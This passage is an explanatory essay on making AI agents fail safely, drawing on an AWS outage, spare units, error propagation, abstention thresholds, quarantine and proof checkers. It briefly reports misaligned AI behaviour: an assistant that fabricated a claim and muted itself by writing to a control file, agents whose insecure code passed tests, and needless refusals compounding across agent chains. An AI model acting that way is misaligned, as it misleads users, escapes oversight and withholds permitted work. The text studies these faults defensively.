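5. Some customers' applications no longer had enough capacity left, and connections failed.

AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers switched off the automatic removal, which returned all the healthy equipment to service and ended the connection errors. The health-checking system was a degraded component that could take healthy ones out of service. If it had stopped completely without removing anything, the healthy equipment would have stayed in service, but so would any broken equipment.

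### Limits, spares and reduced service

AWS's remedy is to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Suppose a service has 100 servers and needs 80 of them. If the load balancer can remove at most ten at once, 90 keep running even when the health check wrongly fails every server. But if 15 servers really are degraded, five of them stay in service, so the system should alert a person when it reaches the limit. When a check that normally flags 6% of the servers flags half, the most likely cause is a fault in the check itself or in something all the servers share.

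Spare units reduce the disruption when a faulty unit stops transmitting. In MARS, two units could do the same work while a third followed along without transmitting. If one of the two stopped, the third started to transmit at once. Restarting the failed unit instead is slower. When Blanc and colleagues reset units in their network, only about 4 in 1,500 rejoined within one round of the timetable, so the researchers recommend duplicating any unit with a critical function.

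A system can also give up part of its work to protect the rest. During the October outage, AWS's service for running customers' short programs lacked capacity, so the company held back jobs that could wait to serve requests that needed an immediate answer. An aircraft's control computers can similarly drop their more advanced functions and still pass on the pilot's commands.

### Explicit errors from AI agents

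An AI agent rarely has a comparator or a guardian, so the first step is to make its failures easy to recognize. During the October outage, an unrecognized failure at Amazon's customer support site locked legitimate customers out for almost three hours. The site was designed to bypass a system that supplied account information if that system failed to respond properly. A complete failure would have triggered the bypass, but the system instead sent invalid responses that the site accepted.

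In the assistant that Wu studied, errors lost their meaning as they passed between programs. One job failed for two days because a model provider's free allowance had run out. The provider's response included that reason, but three programs shortened the message in turn, and the user received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". Wu's remedy is to pass the original cause along with every error.

Wu also added instructions that forbade invention and required labels such as "weak association" on speculative claims. In one job that looks for connections between notes, the targeted kinds of unsupported claim fell by 53% to 92%, and the job went from labelling no claims to labelling about nine a day. This is a before-and-after comparison in a single system. It counts particular patterns of wording, so part of the drop may come from the model phrasing unsupported claims differently.

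Making errors explicit can backfire if nobody monitors them. One of Wu's repairs correctly passed on failures that an earlier version had hidden. About twenty scripts were set to stop at any error, so they began to quit halfway through without alerting anyone. Setting code to continue after errors was no better. When an automated tool added a faulty check to eight jobs, the check crashed in all of them, and the surrounding code kept running without it.

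### Checking results instead of responses

A health check that only tests whether an agent responds will pass an agent that responds with nonsense. Wu found it more productive to read the assistant's output for half an hour a week, as a user would. A language model that reviewed the previous day's output also found real problems, including a claim the assistant had made up. But the reviewing model made mistakes too, such as once reporting that a complete message had been cut short.

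Automatic checks can help when they target a specific fault. In *AgentCheck*, Llama 3.3 handled only one of ten cases in which a tool returned an empty result without an error. When Mazumder and Lia added a check on the format of the tool's data, the model handled four, and with all their fixes it handled seven. The same fixes barely improved its handling of contradictory or irrelevant data, because detecting those requires comparing sources or understanding the question.

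The checks also need testing. For each new check, Wu deliberately breaks the system in the way the check should detect and confirms that the check fails. Wu found the 67 empty checks this way.

### When an agent should decline to answer

An agent can also fall silent by abstaining, which means saying that it doesn't know. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong answer costs *c*, and no answer is worth 0. If the agent's answer has a probability *q* of being right, answering is worthwhile only when

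*q* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the agent should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the agent should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. This rule works only if the agent can estimate that chance. Lee and colleagues' experiments with confident liars show how badly a team can do when it relies on stated confidence.

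Abstaining too often has a cost of its own. Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Decline when in real doubt | 72 | 4 | 24 |
| Decline at the slightest doubt | 42 | 1 | 57 |

Moving from the first policy to the second loses 8 right answers and avoids 16 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Moving from the second to the third loses another 30 right answers and avoids only 3 more wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than ten times as much harm as a right answer does good. Somebody also has to deal with the 57 questions that the agent declined.

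Needless refusals add up in a chain of agents. If each of ten agents needlessly declines 5% of the tasks that reach it, 40% of the tasks are never finished.

Tests of how agents handle faults can miss the harm of distrusting tools that work. Every scenario that Mazumder and Lia scored contained a fault, so an agent that distrusted every tool could do well on their test and be useless in practice. A fair test would include plenty of cases in which the tools work and count how often the agent refused to use a good result.

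### Quarantine

Stopping a faulty agent doesn't remove what it has already written. Its claims may remain in other agents' conversation histories and in shared files, just as node 50's messages kept circulating in the ARPANET after the node left the network. Quarantine therefore has to cover the agent's output too. Other agents should stop reading its messages, and somebody should recheck any work that relied on them.

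Wu's assistant now labels automatic alerts and removes them from the conversation before the model reads it, so that the model can't turn an old alert into advice about an unrelated question. It also stops the model from writing to files that control the surrounding software. The assistant had previously muted itself by writing to such a file.

Removing a suspect component is often easier to justify for AI agents than for servers, because an operator can start a replacement in seconds and removing a healthy agent does little harm. But a replacement that runs on the same model and reads the same files may well repeat the mistake. A partial quarantine is even less disruptive. A suspect agent could keep reading files and drafting text but lose its permission to delete anything or make payments.

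### Proofs that a computer can check

Wrong results can be made harmless more completely in mathematics than in most fields. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. If an AI agent submits a wrong proof, the checker rejects it, and the user loses only computing time. Even an agent that is wrong 99 times out of 100 can be useful, because it can keep trying until the checker accepts a proof.

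The checker therefore makes an unreliable agent fail-silent without needing a second agent that might share the first one's mistakes. It also catches the kind of convincing but wrong proof that Lincoln and Rushby admitted to writing. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Some other tasks have checks that are nearly as good. Anyone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors, or check a proposed timetable for clashes. Software tests are weaker because they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Bai and colleagues' agents wrote insecure code that passed its tests.

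Many tasks people give to AI agents have no such check. Nobody can confirm a forecast until the event, and a doctor may never learn whether a different treatment would have worked better. To find out whether a summary has left out something important, the reader has to read the original, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.
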